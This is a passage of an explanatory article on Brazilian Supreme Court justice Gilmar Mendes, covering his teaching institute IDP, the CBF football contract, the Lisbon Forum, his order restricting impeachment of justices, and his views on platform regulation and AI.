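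Mendes may therefore lecture at IDP, own part of it and receive a share of its profits, but he may not run it. In 2005 he was the rapporteur when the STF provisionally suspended a rule that limited federal judges to a single teaching post. The court reasoned that the Constitution restricts outside work to keep it from interfering with judging, and that this does not always require a limit of one post.

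Mendes says that he teaches while others manage. Correio Braziliense reported in 2023 that he had begun as a partner and that his family now ran the institute. His son Francisco directs it (Leones, 2026, *Gilmar Mendes lamenta queda do Brasil e mira Copa de 2030*). The Rio Times reports that Mendes transferred formal management to Francisco in 2017 and remained a partner. The date would matter if Mendes had managed the school until then, because the ban applied to him from the day he joined the court. But the newspaper names no management post for him, so its account does not establish a breach.

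Some critics think the arrangement is wrong even if it is legal. The political scientist Bruno Coletto told Vilela (2026), in *Gilmar rompeu limites da magistratura e abriu caminho para a nova cultura*, that permission to teach is not permission to be a businessman in legal education. The law expressly lets judges own shares, so this goes too far as a reading of the law, but it is stronger as a criticism of it. A shareholder who never attends a management meeting still gains when the company wins a contract, and the company's customers may have cases before him.

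Several of IDP's customers and sponsors have been in that position. The Federal Senate hired the institute to design and run a postgraduate course in constitutional law. The Rio Times reports that the meatpacking company JBS paid 7.5 million reais between 2008 and 2016 to sponsor IDP's seminars and other events, and that Mendes handled cases involving companies linked to JBS during those years. IDP said in 2017 that it had returned 650,000 reais after the plea bargain of JBS's owners became public. The newspaper notes that there has been no criminal finding against Mendes over the payments.

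### The CartaCapital suit

In 2008, when Mendes was president of the STF, the weekly magazine *CartaCapital* had published a critical investigation of IDP that presented his connection with the institute as ethically doubtful. Mendes sued, arguing that the article denigrated his public image and damaged his credibility.

In November 2010 a São Paulo judge, Adriana Sachsida Garcia, dismissed his claim against the magazine, though the dismissal does not by itself prove everything the article alleged. *CartaCapital* has also reported that Mendes paid 8 million reais to buy out one of his partners. The Organic Law does not forbid such a purchase, but the price, if correct, suggests how much the business had grown from its single classroom.

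### The football contract

In August 2023 IDP agreed to run the CBF Academy, which trains coaches and managers for the Brazilian Football Confederation (CBF). Francisco Mendes signed the ten-year contract for IDP, according to The Rio Times. The newspaper puts the academy's revenue at roughly 9.2 million reais a year and IDP's share at 84 per cent. That would give IDP about 7.7 million, but the same article also treats the whole 9.2 million as IDP's revenue. CBF Academy's *Pós-graduação em finanças no futebol* (2025), a course brochure, states that IDP is a partner in all the academy's programmes.

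Ednaldo Rodrigues was president of the confederation when it signed the contract, and the dispute over his position had already begun. Prosecutors in Rio de Janeiro had challenged changes to the CBF's election rules that shifted power from the clubs to the regional federations, as ALnavío's *Una diputada brasileña pide a la Corte Suprema suspender al presidente* explains. The CBF settled with them in 2022 by promising to reform the rules, and Rodrigues won the election that followed in March. In December 2023 a Rio court annulled the settlement, removed him and appointed an outsider to organise a new election. It held that the autonomy of sports bodies ruled out such a deal with prosecutors, as another STF justice, Mendonça, recounted in his vote.

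FIFA, football's world governing body, threatened sanctions over the removal. The Communist Party of Brazil then brought a direct action before the STF, with Mendes as rapporteur. The party asked the court to confirm that prosecutors may intervene in sports bodies' affairs to protect consumers, including the safety of fans (Dino, 2025, *Voto vista*). Because this was abstract review, the case formally concerned the meaning of two sports statutes, not Rodrigues's job. But if prosecutors had that power, the Rio court's main reason for removing him would no longer hold.

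On 4 January 2024 Mendes suspended the Rio ruling and ordered "the immediate reinstatement" of the leadership elected in 2022, in The42's translation. He saw an evident danger of harm if the CBF had to wait for the full court. A Gazeta do Amapá reported that he acted shortly after receiving opinions he had requested from the Prosecutor-General and the Advocate-General's office, both of which supported reinstatement. The Prosecutor-General was Gonet, Mendes's co-founder at IDP, who still taught there according to MPF's *Currículo*. His opinion therefore does little to ease doubts about a conflict of interest, though the Advocate-General's does more.

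The case against Mendes is that he was a partner in a company that the CBF was paying, and that five months after the contract he restored the CBF president who had signed it. Oliveira (2026) complained in an opinion column, *Tribunais não seguem orientação salarial do STF*, that Mendes had ignored requests to step aside. According to Vilela, Mendes denied any conflict and said that IDP only supplied educational services to the confederation.

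His answer distinguishes IDP from an adviser or ally of Rodrigues, but it does not remove the financial interest, because his critics object to the payments for those services. His legal defence is better. Under STF case law, the ordinary recusal rules do not bind justices in abstract review, and the CBF was only a friend of the court, not a party to the case. Mendes therefore probably broke no recusal rule. The case law still allowed him to withdraw by choice, and the official record in Diário Oficial da União (2025) lists two other justices, Luís Roberto Barroso and Luiz Fux, as recused from the same case.

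On 9 October 2024, Mendes asked the full court to confirm his order. The court adjourned without a decision, and *Cena dos próximos capítulos* (Correio Braziliense, 2024) reported that the case might take up to 90 days to return. Mendes proposed that prosecutors could act in sport to protect collective rights or public property, with courts checking each intervention. He said the state should stay out of internal matters unless a sports body had broken the law or was under investigation. Flávio Dino reached much the same conclusion in June 2025, before Alexandre de Moraes asked for more time. Dino's agreement makes the legal argument look less like a favour to Rodrigues, but it does not settle whether Mendes was the right justice to make it.

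By then Rodrigues had lost the presidency. In February 2025 Mendes had approved a new agreement in which current and former CBF officials accepted the 2022 election as lawful. In May Fernando Sarney, a CBF vice-president who had signed it, asked Mendes to suspend it and reconsider the reinstatement, A Gazeta do Amapá reported. Sarney argued that the signature of a former CBF president, Antônio Carlos Nunes de Lima, might be a forgery. His petition relied on a handwriting report and medical evidence of Nunes's cognitive impairment, according to Congresso em Foco's *Vice da CBF aciona STF contra acordo que manteve Ednaldo no cargo*. Mendes declined to remove Rodrigues but told the Rio court to investigate. The court removed Rodrigues about a week later, and he dropped his appeal. The Senate's sports committee also approved a hearing on Mendes's possible conflict of interest, according to Senado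 Federal.

The contract continued after Rodrigues lost the CBF presidency. Leones reported that IDP was still running the academy's courses in July 2026, under the new president, Samir Xaud. This weakens the suggestion that IDP needed Rodrigues in office to keep its income, though nobody could be sure in January 2024 that the contract would continue without him. Brazil's early exit from the 2026 World Cup revived the dispute, and Oliveira wrote that people concerned with the STF's image feared its effect on that year's elections.

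### The Lisbon Forum

The Lisbon Forum grew out of Luso-Brazilian seminars on constitutional law that Mendes organised with Carlos Blanco de Morais, a professor at the University of Lisbon. The publications in Gonet's CV include a volume from the third seminar, which IDP published in 2015. The organisers are now IDP, the Lisbon law faculty and the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university and research foundation. Luis Felipe Salomão, vice-president of the STJ, helps choose the topics as coordinator of FGV's research centre on the courts, according to Magnavita (2026), a columnist sympathetic to the event.

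The Brazilian press calls the Lisbon Forum "Gilmarpalooza", after the Lollapalooza music festival. The fourteenth edition, on 1–3 June 2026, had the theme of a new international order, technology and sovereignty. Beforehand, Correio Braziliense's *Juristas, políticos e Prêmios Nobel e Pulitzer estarão no Gilmarpalooza* (2026) and The Portugal Post's *Brazilian Judge Calls for Social Media Regulation at Lisbon Forum* (2026) both reported that there would be more than 470 speakers. Magnavita's final count was 432 speakers on 70 panels, with 2,435 accredited participants from 15 countries. The closing session was so full that some people could not get in. Mendes proposed renaming the event the World Forum of Lisbon.

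The guest list explains both the event's appeal and the criticism of it. Correio Braziliense expected Moraes and Dino from the STF, more than a dozen STJ judges, members of the federal audit court, the Prosecutor-General, the central bank president and the president of the Chamber of Deputies. Foreign speakers included the Nobel-winning economist Joel Mokyr. At the thirteenth edition in July 2025, Mendes had shared a panel on administrative reform with the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, according to the programme, Fórum de Lisboa's *O Mundo em Transformação* (2025).

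Critics object most to judges mixing with people who have an interest in their decisions. Coletto told Vilela that academic activities become a problem when they turn into a business that moves a lot of money and creates room for political and legal lobbying. A panel on the last day of the 2026 forum, about the growing number of lawsuits over medical treatment, illustrates the concern. Pablo Meneses, a vice-president of the hospital group Rede D'Or, moderated it and used it to present Instituto Consenso, a new body that supplies technical studies to judges deciding such cases. Magnavita described these studies as a way to protect patients' rights while guarding against fraud and unfounded claims. They may well be useful, since few judges can assess an expensive new drug alone. But hospital companies have a stake in these lawsuits, and a conference gives them a chance to influence how judges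 think about a whole class of cases without the other side's lawyers present.

That does not show that anyone influenced a particular ruling. Mendes describes the Forum as a space for dialogue between universities, public institutions and the private sector, and much of the programme is open academic debate. The Forum also has the formal patronage of Portugal's presidency. Its public panels are easier to defend than the dinners and private meetings around them, which have no audience.

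The other complaint is that Brazilian public bodies pay travel allowances for officials to attend a conference in Lisbon that a justice's own institute co-organises. Mendes answered his critics at the closing session with a Portuguese proverb that nobody escapes a madman's stone or a donkey's kick. The audience applauded, but the proverb was not a response to the complaint about cost. A published list of who travelled at public expense, and for how much, would be a better reply.

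### A code of conduct

Efforts to regulate such contacts have made little progress. The STF's president, Edson Fachin, launched an initiative for an ethics code in March 2026 and chose Cármen Lúcia to lead it, according to The Rio Times. The São Paulo bar submitted a draft that would require justices to publish their schedules, recuse themselves from cases involving relatives up to the third degree, and wait three years after leaving the court before taking certain work. Dias Toffoli and Moraes opposed the idea in the full court. Fachin called a lunch to discuss it but cancelled the lunch when other justices stayed silent. The code had not advanced by the end of April, and Correio Braziliense still described the matter as under discussion in late May, days before the Forum opened.

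The Rio Times does not list Mendes among the code's open opponents, but he would be among the justices it affected most. Requiring justices to publish their schedules could reveal whom they meet in Lisbon outside the panels. The recusal rule could apply to cases involving clients of a company his son directs, depending on how the court worded it and whether it covered abstract review, the type of proceeding in which the football case arose. None of the three proposals would stop him from owning part of IDP or hosting the Forum.

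## Rulings and views as senior justice: the court's powers, digital platforms and AI

Mendes became the STF's senior justice (*decano*) in July 2021, when Marco Aurélio Mello retired. The senior justice speaks for the court on ceremonial occasions and votes second to last in the full court, just before the court's president, so he often knows how a case stands when he votes. Any other influence he has as senior justice depends on persuading his colleagues.

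Mendes has often used his position as senior justice to defend his colleagues. In August 2025, after the United States sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes, he told reporters that most of the court fully supported Moraes, according to Correio Braziliense's *Gilmar rebate críticas sobre ativismo do STF* (2025). He has had less success in influencing how the court is run. In August 2026 he proposed assigning fewer cases by draw and more by related subject. Macia (2026), in *Gilmar propõe mudança que pode ampliar concentração de poder no STF*, reported that this change could concentrate power. The next month the STF's president, Edson Fachin, rejected his request about the agenda and listed only the question of investigating Moraes, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Fachin nega pedido de Gilmar e mantém apenas investigação contra Moraes* (2026).

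His most disputed decision of these years did not need his colleagues' agreement, at least at first. He made it alone, as rapporteur.

### The order on impeaching justices

A 1950 statute, Law 1.079, governs the removal of STF justices. It lists five offences, including party political activity, judging a case despite a legal duty to step aside, and conduct incompatible with the honour and dignity of the office. Any citizen may file a complaint with the Senate, and the Senate's president alone decides whether to open a case.

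Senators then vote twice before the trial, each time by simple majority. Ramalho (2026) explains in *Novo Senado pode reduzir votos exigidos por Gilmar em impeachment de ministros* that 21 votes can be enough to accept the accusation and suspend the justice, because only 41 of the 81 senators need to be present. A suspended justice loses a third of their pay until the verdict. Removal requires two thirds of the Senate, or 54 votes. The Senate has never removed an STF justice.

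In 2025 the small party Solidariedade and the Brazilian Magistrates' Association challenged these rules in ADPFs 1259 and 1260. An ADPF is a "claim of non-compliance", a type of action that Law 9.882 created. On 3 December Mendes suspended much of the procedure as it applied to judges. The same day, the deputy Bibo Nunes drew up an impeachment complaint against him, *Denúncia por crime de responsabilidade*, which quotes the operative part of the ruling in full.

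| | 1950 law | Order of 3 December 2025 | Since 10 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file a complaint | Any citizen | Only the Prosecutor-General | Any citizen |
| Votes needed before the trial | Simple majority of those present | Two thirds | Two thirds |
| Suspension and pay cut before the verdict | Automatic | None | None |
| Content of a justice's rulings as grounds | Not expressly excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

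Mendes (2025) drew on two American scholars to justify the order in *Medida Cautelar na Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental 1.259*. Kim Lane Scheppele has described governments that use lawful reforms to disable the institutions that restrain them, and David Landau has called a similar practice "abusive constitutionalism". Mendes argued that threats of impeachment can have the same effect, because a judge who fears removal may rule as the majority wishes. He added that legislatures can do this too, not only presidents.

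He also recalled how Brazilian dictatorships had treated the court. Getúlio Vargas retired six justices in 1931, and the military regime enlarged the court from 11 seats to 16 in 1965. It later expelled three justices, including Victor Nunes Leal, whose independence Mendes had praised at his own confirmation hearing. These examples show why a court needs protection, but they have little bearing on the 1950 law, because dictators removed those justices by decree, whereas an elected Congress passed the law. It also already required two thirds of the Senate to convict.

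His argument about the earlier votes is more persuasive. If 21 senators can suspend a justice, a minority of the Senate can change the court's composition for months without the votes to convict. Mendes wrote that only a two-thirds threshold filters out opportunistic attacks. He also cited the Prosecutor-General, Paulo Gonet, who had pointed out that a suspended president has a deputy to take over, but a suspended justice leaves the court one member short.

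Gonet's opinion, PGR's *Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental n. 1.259* (2025), backed most of the challenge, including the objection to letting any citizen file a complaint against a justice. He had a stake in that point because the order made him the only person in Brazil who could file one. He had also co-founded IDP with Mendes.

The Senate had defended the law in a brief (Senado Federal, 2025). According to Mendes's summary, it argued that voting thresholds were for Congress to choose, that citizens in a republic may hold power to account, and that suspension was a prudent and reversible precaution. In *Parecer*, the lawyer Leonardo Corrêa (2025) made a similar objection to the order itself, calling it a judicial reconstruction of the statute. On the day Mendes issued the order, the Advocate-General also disagreed and asked him to reconsider it, Correio Braziliense (2025)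 reported. Mendes refused the next day.

The charge of self-interest attracted the most attention. Nunes argued that Mendes had judged his own cause, one of the five offences in the 1950 law. The Brazilian Report's *Self-serving Supreme Court draws Senate rage* described the order as another step by the court to insulate itself from its most aggressive critics. Another Brazilian Report article called the order controversial but said it responded to a genuine threat, because far-right senators were filing impeachment requests whenever they disagreed with a ruling.

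Mendes's interest in the outcome was no greater than that of any other justice. If that interest disqualified him, it would have disqualified all eleven justices, and nobody could have reviewed the law. This is a good reason for the court to hear the case, but it does not explain why one justice should have acted alone. Law 9.882, which Mendes had helped to draft, normally requires an absolute majority of the court for an interim order of this kind. The rapporteur may act alone only during a recess or in cases of extreme urgency or risk of serious harm, and must then submit the order to the full court.

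It is hard to see why the matter was so urgent on 3 December, since the full court was due to consider the case in an online session from 12 to 19 December. Mendes himself soon gave reasons to doubt that any justice was in immediate danger. A week after the order, in a second decision also titled *Medida Cautelar na Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental 1.259*, Mendes (2025) praised the Senate's presidents for their restraint. Davi Alcolumbre had shelved all 36 requests against justices that he examined in his first term, and his successor, Rodrigo Pacheco, had shelved one from the president of the republic.

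The Senate asked Mendes to revoke or suspend the order while it considered a bill to replace the 1950 law, and in his second decision he partly agreed. He restored any citizen's right to file a complaint, saying the Senate should have room to debate that question. He kept the rest of the order, including the two-thirds threshold. The Senate's president could still shelve any complaint, whoever filed it, which limited the practical effect of the concession.

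The full court has neither confirmed nor overturned the rest. According to Ramalho's *Senado pode ignorar ou derrubar liminar que dificulta impeachment* (2026), Mendes released the case for judgment in December 2025, but Fachin had not scheduled it by 13 October 2026. The delay is therefore more Fachin's responsibility than Mendes's. The replacement bill had also stalled in committee. Mendes had written that senators had revised it to reflect much of his order, but Ramalho reported that it still let a simple majority suspend a justice.

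The October 2026 elections have made the order much more important. The right-wing Liberal Party (PL) expects 49 votes for impeachment in the new Senate and wants to open a case against Moraes. Under the 1950 law, 49 votes would be enough to suspend him even with every senator present, but under Mendes's order they would fall five short. Jornal de Brasília's *Impeachment de ministro do STF é bandeira de campanha* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Mendes dismissed impeachment as a campaign banner that would be hard to carry out.

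The Senate could pass a new law, though the Chamber of Deputies would also have to approve it and the president could veto it. The Senate could also ignore the order. It did something similar in 2016, when a single justice ordered it to remove its president, Renan Calheiros. The Senate refused, and the full court then backed down. Jurists whom Ramalho consulted found Mendes's order problematic, but they also worried about defying it.

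### The remarks in Buenos Aires

On 20 November 2026, while attending a legal conference in Argentina, Mendes told the journalist Jorge Fontevecchia in an interview that one of a supreme court's main responsibilities is to preserve democracy and prevent coups, according to Perfil's *Diálogo exclusivo con el decano del Supremo Tribunal de Brasil* (2026). In remarks that Brazilian newspapers picked up, he also conceded that "perhaps we have become too important", because the route to the court is so open that people constantly call on it to intervene, and perhaps it lacks self-restraint. He thought the court's exposure had grown under President Jair Bolsonaro, who often clashed with it, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Gilmar Mendes vê protagonismo excessivo do STF e falta de contenção* (2026).

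He had sounded quite different fifteen months earlier, in August 2025, when his colleague André Mendonça called for judicial self-restraint. Mendes replied that Brazil would probably have had far more than 700,000 covid-19 deaths if the court had been "contained" during the pandemic.

In the Buenos Aires interview, Mendes also spoke about Banco Master, a bank at the centre of a financial scandal. He acknowledged that the bank's contract with the law firm of Moraes's wife had raised suspicions and damaged the court's image (Lucas, 2026, *Gilmar Mendes critica falta de autocontenção no STF e comenta Caso Master*). He did not object to publishing the police reports on the bank's links with justices, but said the affair also involved Congress and the financial regulators.

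The conservative newspaper Gazeta do Povo did not believe in his change of heart. Its editorial *Gilmar Mendes não quer a “autocontenção” de que o STF realmente precisa* (2026) objected that he blamed the drafters of the 1988 Constitution for a problem the justices had created themselves. It argued that politicians take their defeats to the STF because the justices are so willing to overrule Congress. It also accused him of suing or pursuing critics over jokes and puppet videos, and of interrupting and insulting Mendonça at the September session on Moraes.

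Mendes has a point about access. In 2002 he told senators that the list of bodies entitled to bring direct actions worked as a filter, but by 2026 he evidently thought it filtered too little. The impeachment case came from a small party and a judges' association, and the court could not ignore them. But the Constitution's rules on access did not require him to rewrite the voting thresholds on his own, nine days before his colleagues were due to meet. His remarks would be more convincing if he had applied them to that order.

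### Article 19 of the Marco Civil

The Marco Civil da Internet, passed in 2014, is Brazil's basic internet law. Under its Article 19, a platform owed damages for a user's post only if it had failed to obey a court order to remove it. Congress wanted to keep companies from deleting lawful speech out of fear of lawsuits. Article 21 made an exception for intimate images published without consent, for which a platform became liable if it did not act on a notice from the victim.

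The rule reached the STF through two ordinary disputes, one over a fake Facebook profile of a woman in São Paulo state and the other over a group insulting a schoolteacher on Orkut, a social network Google has since closed. The court began judging the cases in November 2024 and paused in December, when Mendonça asked for more time.

In an interview in Zurich during the pause, Mendes said that Brazil was late in regulating social media (Rothenburg and Esposito, 2025, *Estamos atrasados na regulação das redes*). He wanted the court to rule that semester and hoped this would push Congress to pass a more detailed law. He singled out grave crimes and cases in which a company charges for advertising or for promoting a post. The law restricts what judges can say in the press about pending cases. Mendes kept to general categories, but one of them reappeared in his vote five months later.

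In his vote on 11 June 2025, he argued that Article 19 was out of date because a company could know about a crime on its service, leave the material up and owe the victim nothing. He proposed replacing the single rule with four regimes. Article 19 would still apply to offences against honour and to journalistic content, where hasty deletion does most harm to public debate. For most other unlawful posts, a platform would become liable if it ignored a notice, as it already did for intimate images. The third regime covered advertisements and boosted posts, and the fourth covered the most serious crimes, which platforms would have to act on without waiting for a complaint.

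Mendes would presume platforms liable for advertisements and for boosted posts, which someone has paid the platform to show to more people. The platform sold that distribution and could have reviewed the post before accepting the money, so it cannot claim to be only a host. The presumption also shifts the burden of proof, so the platform would have to show that it took reasonable care, rather than the victim having to show that the platform knew about a fraudulent advertisement.

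The court decided the case on 26 June by eight votes to three, with Mendes in the majority. The Rio Times describes Article 19 as struck down, but the court held it only partly unconstitutional and set new rules until Congress legislates. These follow much of the structure of Mendes's vote:

- For crimes and unlawful acts in general, a platform is liable if it fails to act after a notice.
- For offences against honour, a court order is still necessary, although the platform may remove a post after a notice. The old rule also still applies to e-mail and private messages.
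- For paid advertisements, boosted posts and artificial distribution by bots, the court presumes liability. The platform escapes it by showing that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time.
- For a list of grave offences, including terrorism, child sexual abuse and attacks on democracy, platforms must remove material at once. They are liable for systemic failures, and a single missed post does not by itself prove one.

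The presumption does not cover posts that a recommendation algorithm spreads without payment. Dias Toffoli, another justice in the majority, had wanted platforms to be liable without notice for recommended content too. This difference matters because most of what people see on a large platform comes from unpaid recommendations.

Mendonça, Fachin and Nunes Marques dissented. They would have kept the main rule and left any change to Congress. The usual practical objection to the majority's approach is that a company facing damages after every notice will delete doubtful posts to be safe, since it is rarely penalised for removing too much. The majority tried to limit this danger by keeping the old rule for offences against honour, where politicians and companies have the strongest motive to silence critics, but it remains for other kinds of speech.

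In the Zurich interview, Mendes said that the STF commits no abuse when it acts on an "unconstitutional omission" by Congress or the government. His example was public employees' right to strike, which Congress had never regulated, so the court applied the strike law for private companies. The comparison with Article 19 is imperfect because Congress had regulated platform liability in 2014, with a rule that most of the court later considered too weak. The majority found a partial omission because the law gave too little protection to other constitutional rights. If a weak law counts as an omission, though, the court could supplement almost any law.

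### Technofeudalism, digital constitutionalism and AI

By June 2026 Mendes was presenting platform regulation as an international cause. Opening that year's Lisbon Forum, he borrowed the term "technofeudalism" from the Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis. Varoufakis argues that digital platforms have come to resemble feudal estates, whose owners collect rent from everyone who has to live or trade there. *Gilmarpalooza propõe controlar a IA mundo afora, mas há um bug* (Ramalho, 2026) reports that Mendes spoke of citizens reduced to "serfs" of digital corporations and of states bowing to them. According to a participant, he also called for international cooperation to regulate platforms and AI.

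His remedy was digital constitutionalism, the view that constitutional rights should also limit the power of private technology companies. Constitutions traditionally protect people from the state, but the argument is that a company that can decide who is heard in an election campaign also holds a kind of public power. It should therefore accept similar duties, such as giving reasons for removing content and allowing an appeal. The June 2025 judgment put some of this into practice by requiring platforms to set up complaint procedures and publish transparency reports. Mendes has also applied related ideas to the state, as rapporteur in the 2022 case in which the STF limited how federal agencies share citizens' personal data.

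Under the old Article 19, a platform could wait for a judge to decide whether a post was unlawful. Since the judgment, the company often has to decide for itself, quickly and at its own risk. This makes platforms more accountable for harm, but it also gives them more decisions about what Brazilians may say, which does not fit neatly with the speech's concern about digital lords.

Mendes has said much less about AI than about social media. In the Zurich interview he mentioned AI as an example of how fast technology moves, and noted that the electoral court had already regulated its use in campaigns. Those 2024 rules ban deepfakes and require campaigns to label AI-generated material. He was cautious about creating a regulatory agency for the digital sector. He said many people feared that it would become a "superpower", that companies would capture it, or that it would intervene so much that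 free expression suffered.

He does not appear to have taken a public position on Brazil's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023, which would ban some uses of AI and impose duties on high-risk ones. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies set up a special committee to study it but had not voted on it by the end of 2025. His daughter Laura Schertel Mendes, who teaches data protection law at IDP, was rapporteur of the commission of jurists that drafted the original text, but her work is not evidence of his opinion.

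He also does not seem to have addressed catastrophic risks from AI or the possibility of people losing control of it. When he discusses AI, he focuses on the power of the companies that own it and its effects on elections and public debate.

Ramalho, who covers the courts for Gazeta do Povo, accepted that the Lisbon speakers' description of digital power had some logic, but objected that it described the STF equally well. In Brazil, he wrote, ordinary citizens bow to an unelected and opaque group of officials who dominate even legislators and act as editor-in-chief of public opinion. The impeachment order is probably better evidence for his argument than anything the court has done about platforms, because impeachment is the main way elected politicians can hold a justice to account, and one justice made it harder to use.

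Mendes defends the court by arguing that somebody has to enforce limits when the other branches fail. In the newspaper article *Democracia e Poder Legislativo no século XXI*, Mendes (2025) credited the survival of Brazilian democracy above all to the firmness of the judiciary. He made the case in more detail in August 2025, recalling that governors and mayors had "knocked on the court's door" because the federal government was obstructing their response to covid-19. The STF backed them, and he said it even had to order the start of vaccination. He rejected the word "activism" for this because the Constitution guarantees a right to health.

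His claim about how many people would otherwise have died cannot be checked, but in 2020 the court did uphold the power of states and cities to take their own health measures, many of which the president opposed. This is a strong example of a court restraining a government, but it does less to answer Ramalho's question about who restrains the court.
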